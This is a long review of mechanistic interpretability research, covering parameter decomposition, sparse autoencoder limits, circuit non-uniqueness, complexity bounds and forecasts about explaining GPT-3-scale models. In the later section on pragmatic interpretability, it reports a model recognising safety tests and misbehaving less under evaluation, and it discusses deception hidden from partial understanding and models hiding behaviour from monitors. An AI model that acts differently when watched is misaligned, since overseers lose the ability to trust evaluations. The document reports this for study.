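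In toy models whose mechanisms researchers know in advance, parameter decomposition can find the right parts even when they are in superposition or span several neurons or layers. The 2025 method found these parts more accurately than its predecessor and avoided making the components too small. Researchers also used it to find the induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial copying task.

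### Decomposing a whole small language model

Checking every choice of the numbers mᵢ is impossible, so the 2025 method sampled them at random. Random choices seldom find the worst case. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an optimiser that searches for the choice that changes the model's predictions most. Their loss has five terms, each with its own weighting:

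loss = worst-case change in predictions + change under random choices + total importance + penalty for frequent use + size of the leftover weights

The penalty for frequent use stops one subcomponent from serving two unrelated functions, such as one for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The leftover weights are the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents.

The team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on general text. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, but not its embeddings. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were important on each token.

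| What the model runs on | Loss | Compute-equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| its original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| random strengths for unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these scores with the 10 per cent that OpenAI reported for a dictionary on one layer of GPT-4, and note that their own cover the whole model. But GPT-4 has far more abilities to lose than a four-layer model, so similar scores don't mean that the methods work equally well. The row for importance above 0 is the fairest test of the claim that about 205 subcomponents are enough on each token. In that row, the decomposition predicts as well as a model about an eighth of the way through its training.

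The worst case is much worse. After 20 steps of searching for harmful choices, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, and the predictions bore no resemblance to the original ones. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because an optimiser can combine tiny accidental effects that never matter in practice into a large one, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

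Unlike the latents in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the subcomponents did not keep splitting when more were available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, on a slightly different count from the one above. Splitting one mechanism into many specialised copies doesn't help here, because the copies not used on a given token could be at any strength and would disturb the result.

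The method also applies to attention, unlike transcoders. The model has a typical previous-token head in its second layer, but several other heads there also attend to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produce much of this behaviour across these heads. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing others had little effect. If GPT-2 works the same way, the heads in its known circuits may be parts of mechanisms spread across several heads.

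To test their understanding, the researchers manually edited one subcomponent that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon. They changed its output so that the model would continue with the letter "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers had picked a case that looked easy, and the experiment changed one behaviour without explaining the chain of computation behind it.

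### Larger models, one matrix at a time

In *Interpreting language model parameters*, a forum post about the paper, the developers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. As of October 2026, the 67-million-parameter model still appears to be the largest language model that anyone has decomposed more or less completely.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) worked with much larger models but decomposed only one matrix in each: an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, another in Gemma 2 2B, and an attention matrix in Qwen3-8B. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of weight components together. Each component is switched on by one latent, and the active components have to reproduce the matrix's output directly, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

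In a test of whether components are interpretable, a language model sees five texts, four of which activate a component, and has to find the odd one out. On the Gemma matrix, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time for the new method and 20 per cent of the time, which is chance, for Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The comparison comes from the new method's developers and uses their settings, but it is a reason to doubt that the older method is ready for deep models.

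However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original matrix and that the model tolerate any combination of removals, because these had mixed or harmful effects on their results. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Without the two requirements, the components are harder to defend as the model's own parts, and the objections to transcoder latents may apply to them too.

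Cao and colleagues also applied the method to the indirect object task. Without using the published circuit in training, they found weight components for duplicate-token detection in head 3.0 and for induction in head 5.5, both of which feed a component in the S-inhibition head 8.6. These results agree with what Wang and colleagues found by path patching, and also show which part of each head's weights performs its function.

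### Do these methods explain GPT-2?

| Work | Model | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | new sparse models of Python code | three circuits, traced by hand |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | a new four-layer dense model | every matrix except the embeddings |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B | one full matrix in each, plus parts of GPT-2's indirect object circuit |

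A weight-sparse transformer's circuits can describe exactly how it closes a string or counts brackets, but GPT-2 is a different model and may do these things in another way. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with mostly the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained with different random seeds. However, models could have trouble with the same tokens even if they use different methods. Bridges could provide better evidence about whether the methods match, but so far they connect sparse models only to a small dense model trained on Python code.

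Parameter decomposition breaks down the released weights themselves, and in Bushnaq and colleagues' version the subcomponents and the leftover add up to those weights exactly. If the method worked on GPT-2, it would therefore explain GPT-2 itself. Other researchers have applied the 2025 method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but they did not measure whether the model's predictions survive the worst-case choice of subcomponents to remove.

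GPT-2 small has 85 million non-embedding weights, three times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and 12 layers instead of four. Decomposing it fully looks like a realistic next step, though the poor result on Gemma suggests that the extra depth could cause problems. GPT-3 has about 6,200 times as many non-embedding weights as the model they decomposed.

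## Theoretical limits on disentangling

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both assume that a model consists of many simple parts. Even with unlimited compute, both methods could fail if a model's features have a different form, or if many decompositions fit the evidence equally well. Theoretical work on these problems mostly concerns tiny or idealised networks, so its implications for a model with 175 billion parameters are uncertain.

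### Days of the week in a circle

A latent has one direction and one activation, so it can represent only how strongly something is present. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features need more than one dimension. In the paper, a feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. If a place's latitude and longitude vary independently, a model could give each its own direction. The position of a point on a circle can't be split this way, because its horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one.

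To find such features in GPT-2 small, the team took the latents in Bloom's dictionaries, grouped those that point in similar directions, and rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time. In layer 7, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle. Another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. In a ranking of 1,000 groups by how hard they were to split, the days group came 9th, the months group 28th and the years group 15th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

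GPT-2 doesn't seem to use these circles for arithmetic. It got 8 of 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is" right, and 10 of 144 similar prompts about months, about as good as guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. The circle is part of how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do the task, because when Engels and colleagues moved the day to another point on the circle in the early layers of these models, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole vector.

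In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) questioned whether the points between the days of the week mean anything. They fitted a smooth ring through the positions of the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring, but adding a clock time to the text moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as adding "very rainy" did. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL had similar regions where moving the activation hardly changed the predictions.

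If the days of the week are seven separate states, seven latents could represent them, although a list of latents would leave out the circular order that Mistral uses to add days. Features that vary continuously would be a bigger problem.

### Covering a surface with latents

Suppose a feature can be anywhere on a circle of radius one, a simple example of a manifold (a curve or surface, possibly with many dimensions). Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reproduce every point, but most points need two of them, and their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced latents, the lowest possible average is 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006. The L1 penalty is proportional to this sum, so adding latents keeps lowering the training loss even though they all describe the same circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in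 the presence of feature manifolds*, trained dictionaries on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. They use the term "tiling" for covering a manifold with many latents in this way.

Tiling uses up latents that could have represented other features. The paper models this by assuming that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions, which isn't true of features in superposition. The total loss is then

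p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it when it has nᵢ latents. For example, suppose a circle occurs on one token in 100 and another latent would lower its loss by 0.001 each time. That latent reduces the average loss by 0.00001. A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, and whose loss is at most 1, can reduce it by no more than 0.000001. Training therefore favours the tenth or fiftieth latent on a common circle over the first latent on a rare feature.

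To see how this affects large dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with a thousand times as many latents would find only about 126 times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because so many of the latents went to a single very common manifold.

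It is unclear whether real dictionaries have this problem. The team measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, since a feature can be more or less strongly present. Heavy tiling would also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but the team found few among the working latents in the Gemma dictionaries it checked.

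The paper estimates α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma latents activate. This seems to be a mistake. The frequencies fall roughly as i^−0.57 to i^−0.74, so the paper's own formula gives a negative α, which suggests the harmless case. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries handle continuous structures poorly, combining latents that span the whole manifold with latents that each cover a small patch.

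If tiling wastes most latents in a model of GPT-3's size, increasing the dictionary from a million latents per layer to a billion would reveal far fewer rare concepts than Anthropic's frequency rule predicts. Researchers could group the latents that tile each manifold, but this wouldn't recover features the dictionary never learned.

### One network, several explanations

Even a very small network can have more than one explanation. The network below computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1:

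first neuron = ReLU(A + B)

second neuron = ReLU(A + B − 0.5)

output = 3 × first neuron − 4 × second neuron

| A | B | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One explanation is that the first neuron computes "A or B", if any activation above zero counts as yes, and the second computes "A and B", if only its highest activation counts as yes. The output is then "A or B, but not both". The reverse explanation, in which the first neuron computes "and" and the second computes "or", also fits every row.

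We can test the two explanations by setting the first neuron to 2 and leaving the second at 0.5. The first explanation predicts an output of 1, because "or" is true and "and" is false, while the second predicts 0, because both are true. The actual output is 4, which is closer to 1, so the intervention supports the first explanation.

Interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations of a network to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own, and an average of 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons in each circuit. They then proposed two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each algorithm's intermediate values responded correctly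 to interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches that passed the intervention test rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

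These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, while GPT-2 has to continue varied text, so many explanations that fit a narrow task would fail on other text. However, circuit researchers usually study narrow tasks, and they accept circuits that are less than 90 per cent faithful. A model with 175 billion parameters could also contain far more alternative circuits.

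Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control the model. Non-uniqueness is therefore mainly a problem for claims that particular latents or circuits are the ones the model actually uses.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers can choose between circuits by preferring the smallest, but finding it could take too long. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, and GPT-3's 9,216 heads can form about 10²⁷⁷⁴. These counts alone don't make the search hard, since navigation software finds the shortest route without checking every route.

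*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits in a neural network. Méloux and colleagues cite it as evidence that questions about a network's internals are intrinsically hard to compute, and that interpretability may therefore have fundamental limits. Computer scientists generally prove such results by showing that a network's weights can encode difficult logic puzzles. A method that quickly found the smallest circuit in every network would then also solve those puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

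This kind of proof concerns the worst case. A network built to encode a puzzle may be impossible to analyse in practice, but training on text doesn't necessarily produce such a network. Researchers can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest, as automatic circuit discovery does. Removing each attention head in turn takes 144 tests on GPT-2 small and 9,216 on GPT-3. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of components studied.

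Computational hardness is a more serious obstacle to guarantees about a circuit than to finding one. Researchers might find a useful circuit in a GPT-3-sized model but be unable to prove that no smaller circuit would work, or that no combination of the removed parts matters. Bushnaq and colleagues' worst-case search found combinations that do matter even in a small language model.

### How many features fit in a layer

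*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. This limit matters for disentangling GPT-3 because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the model's width, and if GPT-3 used that many features, nobody could list them all.

One argument starts by counting the bits in a network's weights. Suppose each new feature is the AND of two existing ones, such as "the text is French" and "the text is about law". A million existing features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so it takes about 39 bits to specify one pair. An architecture that can compute any list of k such features, given the right weights, therefore needs at least 39k bits of weights. At 16 bits per weight, this limits GPT-2 small to about 51 million such features and GPT-3 to about 72 billion.

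Adler and Shavit show that the number of features a layer can compute, given n neurons and a fixed number of bits per weight, is at most proportional to n²/log n. They also construct a network that comes close to this limit, so the limit can't be much lower in general. It holds even if only two input features are active at a time, and even if the network makes some errors.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how one layer can compute the ANDs of many pairs of features at once. Each neuron is connected to a random set of features and activates when at least two of them are present. The average activation of all neurons connected to both A and B indicates whether both features are present. If A and C are present instead, a few of these neurons still activate because they are also connected to C, but most don't, so the average stays close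 to zero. This works only if few features are present at a time. With added error-correcting layers, a deep network of width d can carry out logical computations with about d^1.5 features per layer.

The table applies both results to one layer of each model, ignoring unknown constants and, for the first row, logarithmic factors.

| Estimate per layer | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| d^1.5, which Hänni and colleagues' construction achieves | 21,000 | 1.4 million |
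| n²/log₂ n, with n as the stream's width | 62,000 | 11 million |
| n²/log₂ n, with n as the number of MLP neurons | 810,000 | 155 million |

The last two rows give two possible values for the upper limit, because a transformer's layers don't have the square matrices that the theory assumes. An MLP has 8d² weights, while the two rows assume d² and 16d². The constants could move any of these numbers up or down by a factor of ten or more. Real features may also be graded or continuous, but the theory covers only properties that are present or absent.

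If the estimates are roughly right, dictionaries with tens or hundreds of millions of latents could cover everything one layer of GPT-3 newly computes. The residual stream also carries features from earlier layers, so a complete dictionary might need to be larger. Training dictionaries with 17 million latents per layer would already take about 30 times GPT-3's training compute, so a complete set would take a very large amount of compute, but the number of latents would not be exponentially large.

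Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already lets a probe read off the AND of any two input features. Being able to read a combination from a model's activations is therefore not evidence that the model learned to compute it.

### Unsolved models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks for testing whether researchers can understand a model completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

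ARC counts something as an explanation only if it leads to an estimate of the model's accuracy. The estimate has to come from reasoning about the weights, not from running the model on examples. ARC judges it in two ways:

- **Error for a given amount of compute.** The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from testing the model on random inputs with the same compute.
- **Surprise accounting.** Every check of the weights whose result couldn't have been predicted adds to a total, measured in bits, as does any part of the accuracy that remains unexplained. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights.

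The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. Its output has a few linear pieces, and ARC checked each one. The checks added up to about 40 bits, plausibly as much information as training had to determine. ARC used them to predict an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This took only a handful of calculations, while random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples. For the 32-parameter model, which handles three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of random testing.

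The next model ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Some of its neurons are easy to understand. After the model reads each number, neuron 2 holds the largest of the earlier numbers, or zero if they were all negative, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the new number exceeds that value. For example, after the model reads 3 and then 5, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 2. At the next step, neuron 2 adds these values to get 5.

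ARC explained five neurons in this way and used the same idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those in the handmade one. It also couldn't use what it had learned to estimate the trained model's accuracy well. Testing the model on 1,000 random lists would typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points, and ARC says that doing as well from the weights with the same compute would be a major breakthrough.

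*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks how the weights transform the distribution of inputs, and it beats random sampling on wide MLPs with random weights. Trained networks are harder to analyze because their accuracy depends on the particular structure they have learned.

GPT-2 small has nearly 290,000 times as many parameters as the unsolved 432-parameter model. Applying ARC's standard to it would mean deriving its loss of about 3.3 from its weights and a mathematical description of web text. Nobody has such a description, whereas the inputs in ARC's list task come from a simple known distribution. ARC argues that fully understanding the tiny models in *AlgZoo* is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks.

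That seems right for full understanding, but ARC's standard is much stricter than any of the four meanings of "disentangled". Someone could correctly predict when GPT-2 will choose the wrong name without being able to calculate its accuracy from the weights. The 432-parameter model may also be unusually tangled for its size, because it has only 16 neurons for the whole task. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, extra width made the circuits smaller, so a large model might do a simple task in a way that is easier to follow.

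## Forecasts and researchers' judgements about 2030

The best-known forecasts about interpretability come from the heads of two AI companies and from prediction markets. None of them is about disentangling a GPT-3-sized model by the end of 2030.

### Targets for 2027 and 2028

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set the earliest date. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that his company's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the check-up he has in mind to a medical scan. It would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power and how users might get round its safety training. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again.

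This doesn't require disentangling the model. An auditor might catch most problems with probes and written explanations of activations while most of the model's computation remained unexplained. Amodei also points out that even if researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge.

The date is also more of a goal than a prediction. In the same essay, Amodei says he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He wants it sooner because he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

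Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and this estimate is the more relevant part of his essay for GPT-3. If each layer of GPT-3 needed a billion latents, training the dictionaries would take more than a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3 itself.

Eric Ho, the founder and chief executive of Goodfire, went further in a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. The host introduced him by saying he predicted that people will "fully decode neural nets by 2028". When she later asked whether and when anyone would confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and invited her to hold him to it.

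That will be difficult, because he named no model and no test. He also said that the answer might not consist of features and circuits, and might require a new idea of what a network's units of computation are. Elsewhere in the interview he conceded that the concepts found by sparse autoencoders were not yet clean, and that Goodfire could not yet make precise edits to a model without side effects. His company sells interpretability, so he has a commercial interest in an optimistic forecast. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so the two companies' optimism is not entirely independent.

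*Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes* gives a third estimate, which has no deadline. It puts the chance that tensor networks will solve the full problem of interpretability at 40 per cent. Tensor networks are an alternative design for language models. Its author works on them and expects them to be at most 15 per cent slower than the usual design. Success would produce new models that people can understand, but it would not explain GPT-2 or GPT-3.

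### What the prediction markets measure

Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana, on questions that other users write. The price of a bet serves as an estimate of the probability.

The prediction market with the most relevant title, Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, stood at 33 per cent in April 2026. It resolves to yes once the research community widely agrees that it fully understands the model's internal operations across a broad range of tasks. The rules don't allow partial percentages, so the 33 per cent is not an estimate of how much of GPT-2 researchers have explained. There is no deadline, so anyone who bets against a solution may never collect. A commenter pointed out that the title and the rules don't match, and suggested replacing the market.

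The market's rules are also inconsistent, requiring an understanding of most of GPT-2's computations in one passage and all of them in another. They also leave the model's size unclear, because they refer to the "standard" model that OpenAI released in 2019, and OpenAI released four sizes that year.

Only eight people had traded in this Manifold market, for a total of 425 mana. A year earlier it had six traders and a price of 36 per cent. The price hardly moved while OpenAI published its work on sparse circuits and Goodfire decomposed a small language model, probably because almost nobody was trading.

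Leo Gao of OpenAI opened a prediction market on whether researchers will solve interpretability by 2028. He was willing to resolve it to yes even if AI assistants did much of the work. He wanted the price to show whether people believed in this direction of research. One reader objected that a low price wouldn't settle the question, because ideas developed along the way could be useful even if nobody fully understands a model by 2028. Rigorous study of small systems might reveal which assumptions behind sparse autoencoders are wrong.

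Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, posed the question *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...* on the prediction market Manifold. By May 2026, it had 789 traders, 400,000 mana in trades and a price of 26 per cent. It resolves to yes if, in Yudkowsky's judgement, someone finds a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, before the rise of deep learning. Stored facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, don't count, and neither do spatial coordinates or standard algorithms that a model has learned by itself. According to a comment on Manifold, the discovery must also reveal something about representations in general.

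Most circuits that researchers have traced would probably fail this test. A programmer in 2006 would have understood how to eliminate a repeated name or judge nesting depth from an average. Even the global workspace, to which Anthropic compares its J-space, is an older idea from cognitive science.

Yudkowsky argues that programs built with the methods known in 2006 couldn't hold a realistic conversation or invent a funny joke, so an explanation made up only of those methods must leave out whatever lets language models do these things. This is a serious objection to treating the circuits found so far as a representative sample, though language models might get their abilities from combining millions of familiar parts. The market is only loosely related to disentangling, because researchers could explain all of GPT-2 and find nothing new, or find one unfamiliar pattern and leave the rest of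 the model unexplained.

One market that has already resolved was based on a list of 200 open problems in the field, published in December 2022 by Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) opened the following July, when 12 of the problems had existing work listed beside them. By the start of 2025 the number was 29, and the market resolved at 14 per cent. In September 2024 it had stood at 23 per cent, equivalent to 46 problems.

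The eight traders were therefore too optimistic about a date only a few months away. But the count is a poor measure of progress, because a problem that someone has worked on isn't necessarily solved, and researchers may have worked on other problems without anyone adding their results to the table.

### Full understanding or practical tools

Progress by 2030 also depends on how many researchers work on the problem, and one of the largest teams has changed its aims. In July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely. He had once thought it had a low chance of being enormously important, but now thought it had a high chance of being moderately important. Wiblin suggested that partial understanding can't guarantee safety because, if researchers understand 90 per cent of a model, deception could be in the other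 10 per cent.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the whole team had moved from reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety. The team now tests its progress on "proxy tasks", such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It starts with the simplest methods, including reading what the model writes about its own reasoning, and tries more complicated ones only when those fail.

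Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model had stopped misbehaving altogether in safety tests because it had learned to recognise them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They needed very little understanding of Sonnet to repair the test this way, because they had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better.

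Google DeepMind's team had also lost confidence in its earlier measures of progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later thought it had learned little from lowering their reconstruction error. Nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would let researchers do. The team thinks that even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by its results on practical tasks.

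It lists several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Features may be in superposition across layers as well as within them, the error in dictionaries shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Modern models also produce answers through long reasoning, conversations and software tools. Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones.

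These last two obstacles matter much less for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers can study how either model predicts one token from a fixed text, which involves no tools or long chain of reasoning. A sparse model with GPT-3's abilities might also be affordable, even though a sparse version of today's best models isn't. Google DeepMind's pessimism about reverse-engineering therefore partly concerns a harder problem than disentangling these two models.

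Gao makes the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, though he stresses that he isn't speaking for OpenAI's whole team. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a little information, but together they may give the wrong picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state and can reveal many false assumptions at once. Gao argues that seeing the internal state matters most when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour, for example when a model might be behaving well only to avoid correction.

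He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when a new design will break it. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail eventually, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao proposes designing better measures of interpretability and using them to improve models until researchers have an interpretable version of GPT-1, GPT-2's 2018 predecessor. They would then use what they learned to build an interpretable GPT-2. Both would be new models, although Gao guesses that researchers could extend the techniques to existing ones. He gives no dates and accepts that full understanding might be impossible. He also admits that neurons chosen at random from his sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

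One critic replied to the post by asking what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model without relying on another system, the critic argued, it is unattainable, because the model has absorbed too much detail about the world for a person to hold in mind. Allowing plenty of time for each question doesn't help, since a perfect answer has to rule out any hidden structure that would make it wrong. A good approximate argument might be enough in practice, and the critic used to be more hopeful about this. But self-repair and negative heads make even approximate arguments difficult, and the critic saw little reason to call such a modest goal ambitious.

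Gao's best answer is that a field can make progress without perfectly defining its goal. AI developers have improved their models without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence. He thinks interpretability can progress too, because researchers are still far from a perfect score on the substitution tests he proposes. These tests also partly address Google DeepMind's complaint about reconstruction error, because they check how substituting an explanation affects the model's behaviour.

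The objection about self-repair is weaker than it looks, at least for GPT-2, because researchers can partly explain self-repair through copy suppression. Parameter decomposition also tests many combinations of removals, although it does badly on the worst combinations. The objection about detail is harder to answer because no one could memorise the facts GPT-3 stores. Understanding the model would have to mean knowing its general mechanisms and being able to look up the rest.

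Another reader of Gao's post, a self-described mathematician, suggested that researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation that covers them all. The circuits traced in GPT-2 are compatible with this, since each one applies to a narrow set of texts. Researchers could still predict such a model's behaviour, but they would need a large collection of local explanations and a way of knowing which one applies.

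Supporters of full understanding also argue that the pragmatic approach may teach a model to hide bad behaviour, if developers detect the behaviour with an internal signal and then change the model to reduce that signal. One supporter argued in the same discussion that if developers understood the cause of the behaviour, they could correct the cause itself. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related criticism, that trying to improve measured results crowds out efforts to understand models. It gives the example of natural-language autoencoders, whose explanations may be false and can't be traced to particular parts of an activation.

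Google DeepMind replies, with good reason, that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can use an explanation to predict how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour, then test the prediction. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too much, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on an easy test but miss real deception. Even so, researchers can pass many such tests with a very incomplete account of the model, so these tasks give them little reason to explain the rest.

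The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop, and Gao's critic likes most of the research Gao recommends. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published in December 2025, argues that both camps are right about something important but also miss something.

Researchers mainly disagree about how soon the work has to produce results. Google DeepMind's team wants them within about ten years and gives particular weight to the next two to five. A supporter of the ambitious approach suggested calling a line of research promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Ten years from that discussion is the end of 2035, so someone could accept this standard and still expect GPT-3-scale models to be mostly tangled in 2030.

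### What automation could change

The amount of work is a strong reason to doubt that people alone could finish by 2030. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of interacting circuits. Even if each took only a day, as the simple circuits in OpenAI's sparse model did, a million circuits would take one person 4,000 years at 250 working days a year. In 2025 Nanda estimated that the field had a couple of hundred people, who would need about 20 years if they did nothing else.

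AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, could remove this limit because thousands of copies can work at once. Some of the work, such as labelling latents, is already automated, and Ho points out that the labels should improve as language models do. Researchers have also made some investigations systematic enough for agents to do, which Google DeepMind counts among the field's successes. One agent can search many combinations of heads and layers for a particular structure while another reviews the results.

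This helps with research, but it isn't evidence that an agent can explain a whole model. Agents may also remember the answers to familiar test cases, as GPT-5 at least partly did with the indirect object circuit. A better test would be to have an agent explain a circuit that no one has published and predict the model's behavior on inputs the agent hasn't seen it run on.

Checking results is likely to become the bottleneck, since even experienced researchers often accept explanations that later turn out to be wrong. Nanda told Wiblin about a well-known study that seemed to edit a model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome. Later work suggested that the edit had left the original fact in place and added a much stronger signal for Rome. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack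 Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". Nanda also said one of his own papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and that he was still not entirely sure about the last one.

An agent rewarded for plausible explanations could produce thousands of mistakes like this. A faithfulness score doesn't fully solve the problem, because pruning can find small, accurate circuits even for tasks that a model never learned. Agents would optimise whatever score they were given, so weak tests would become more dangerous as the agents became more capable.

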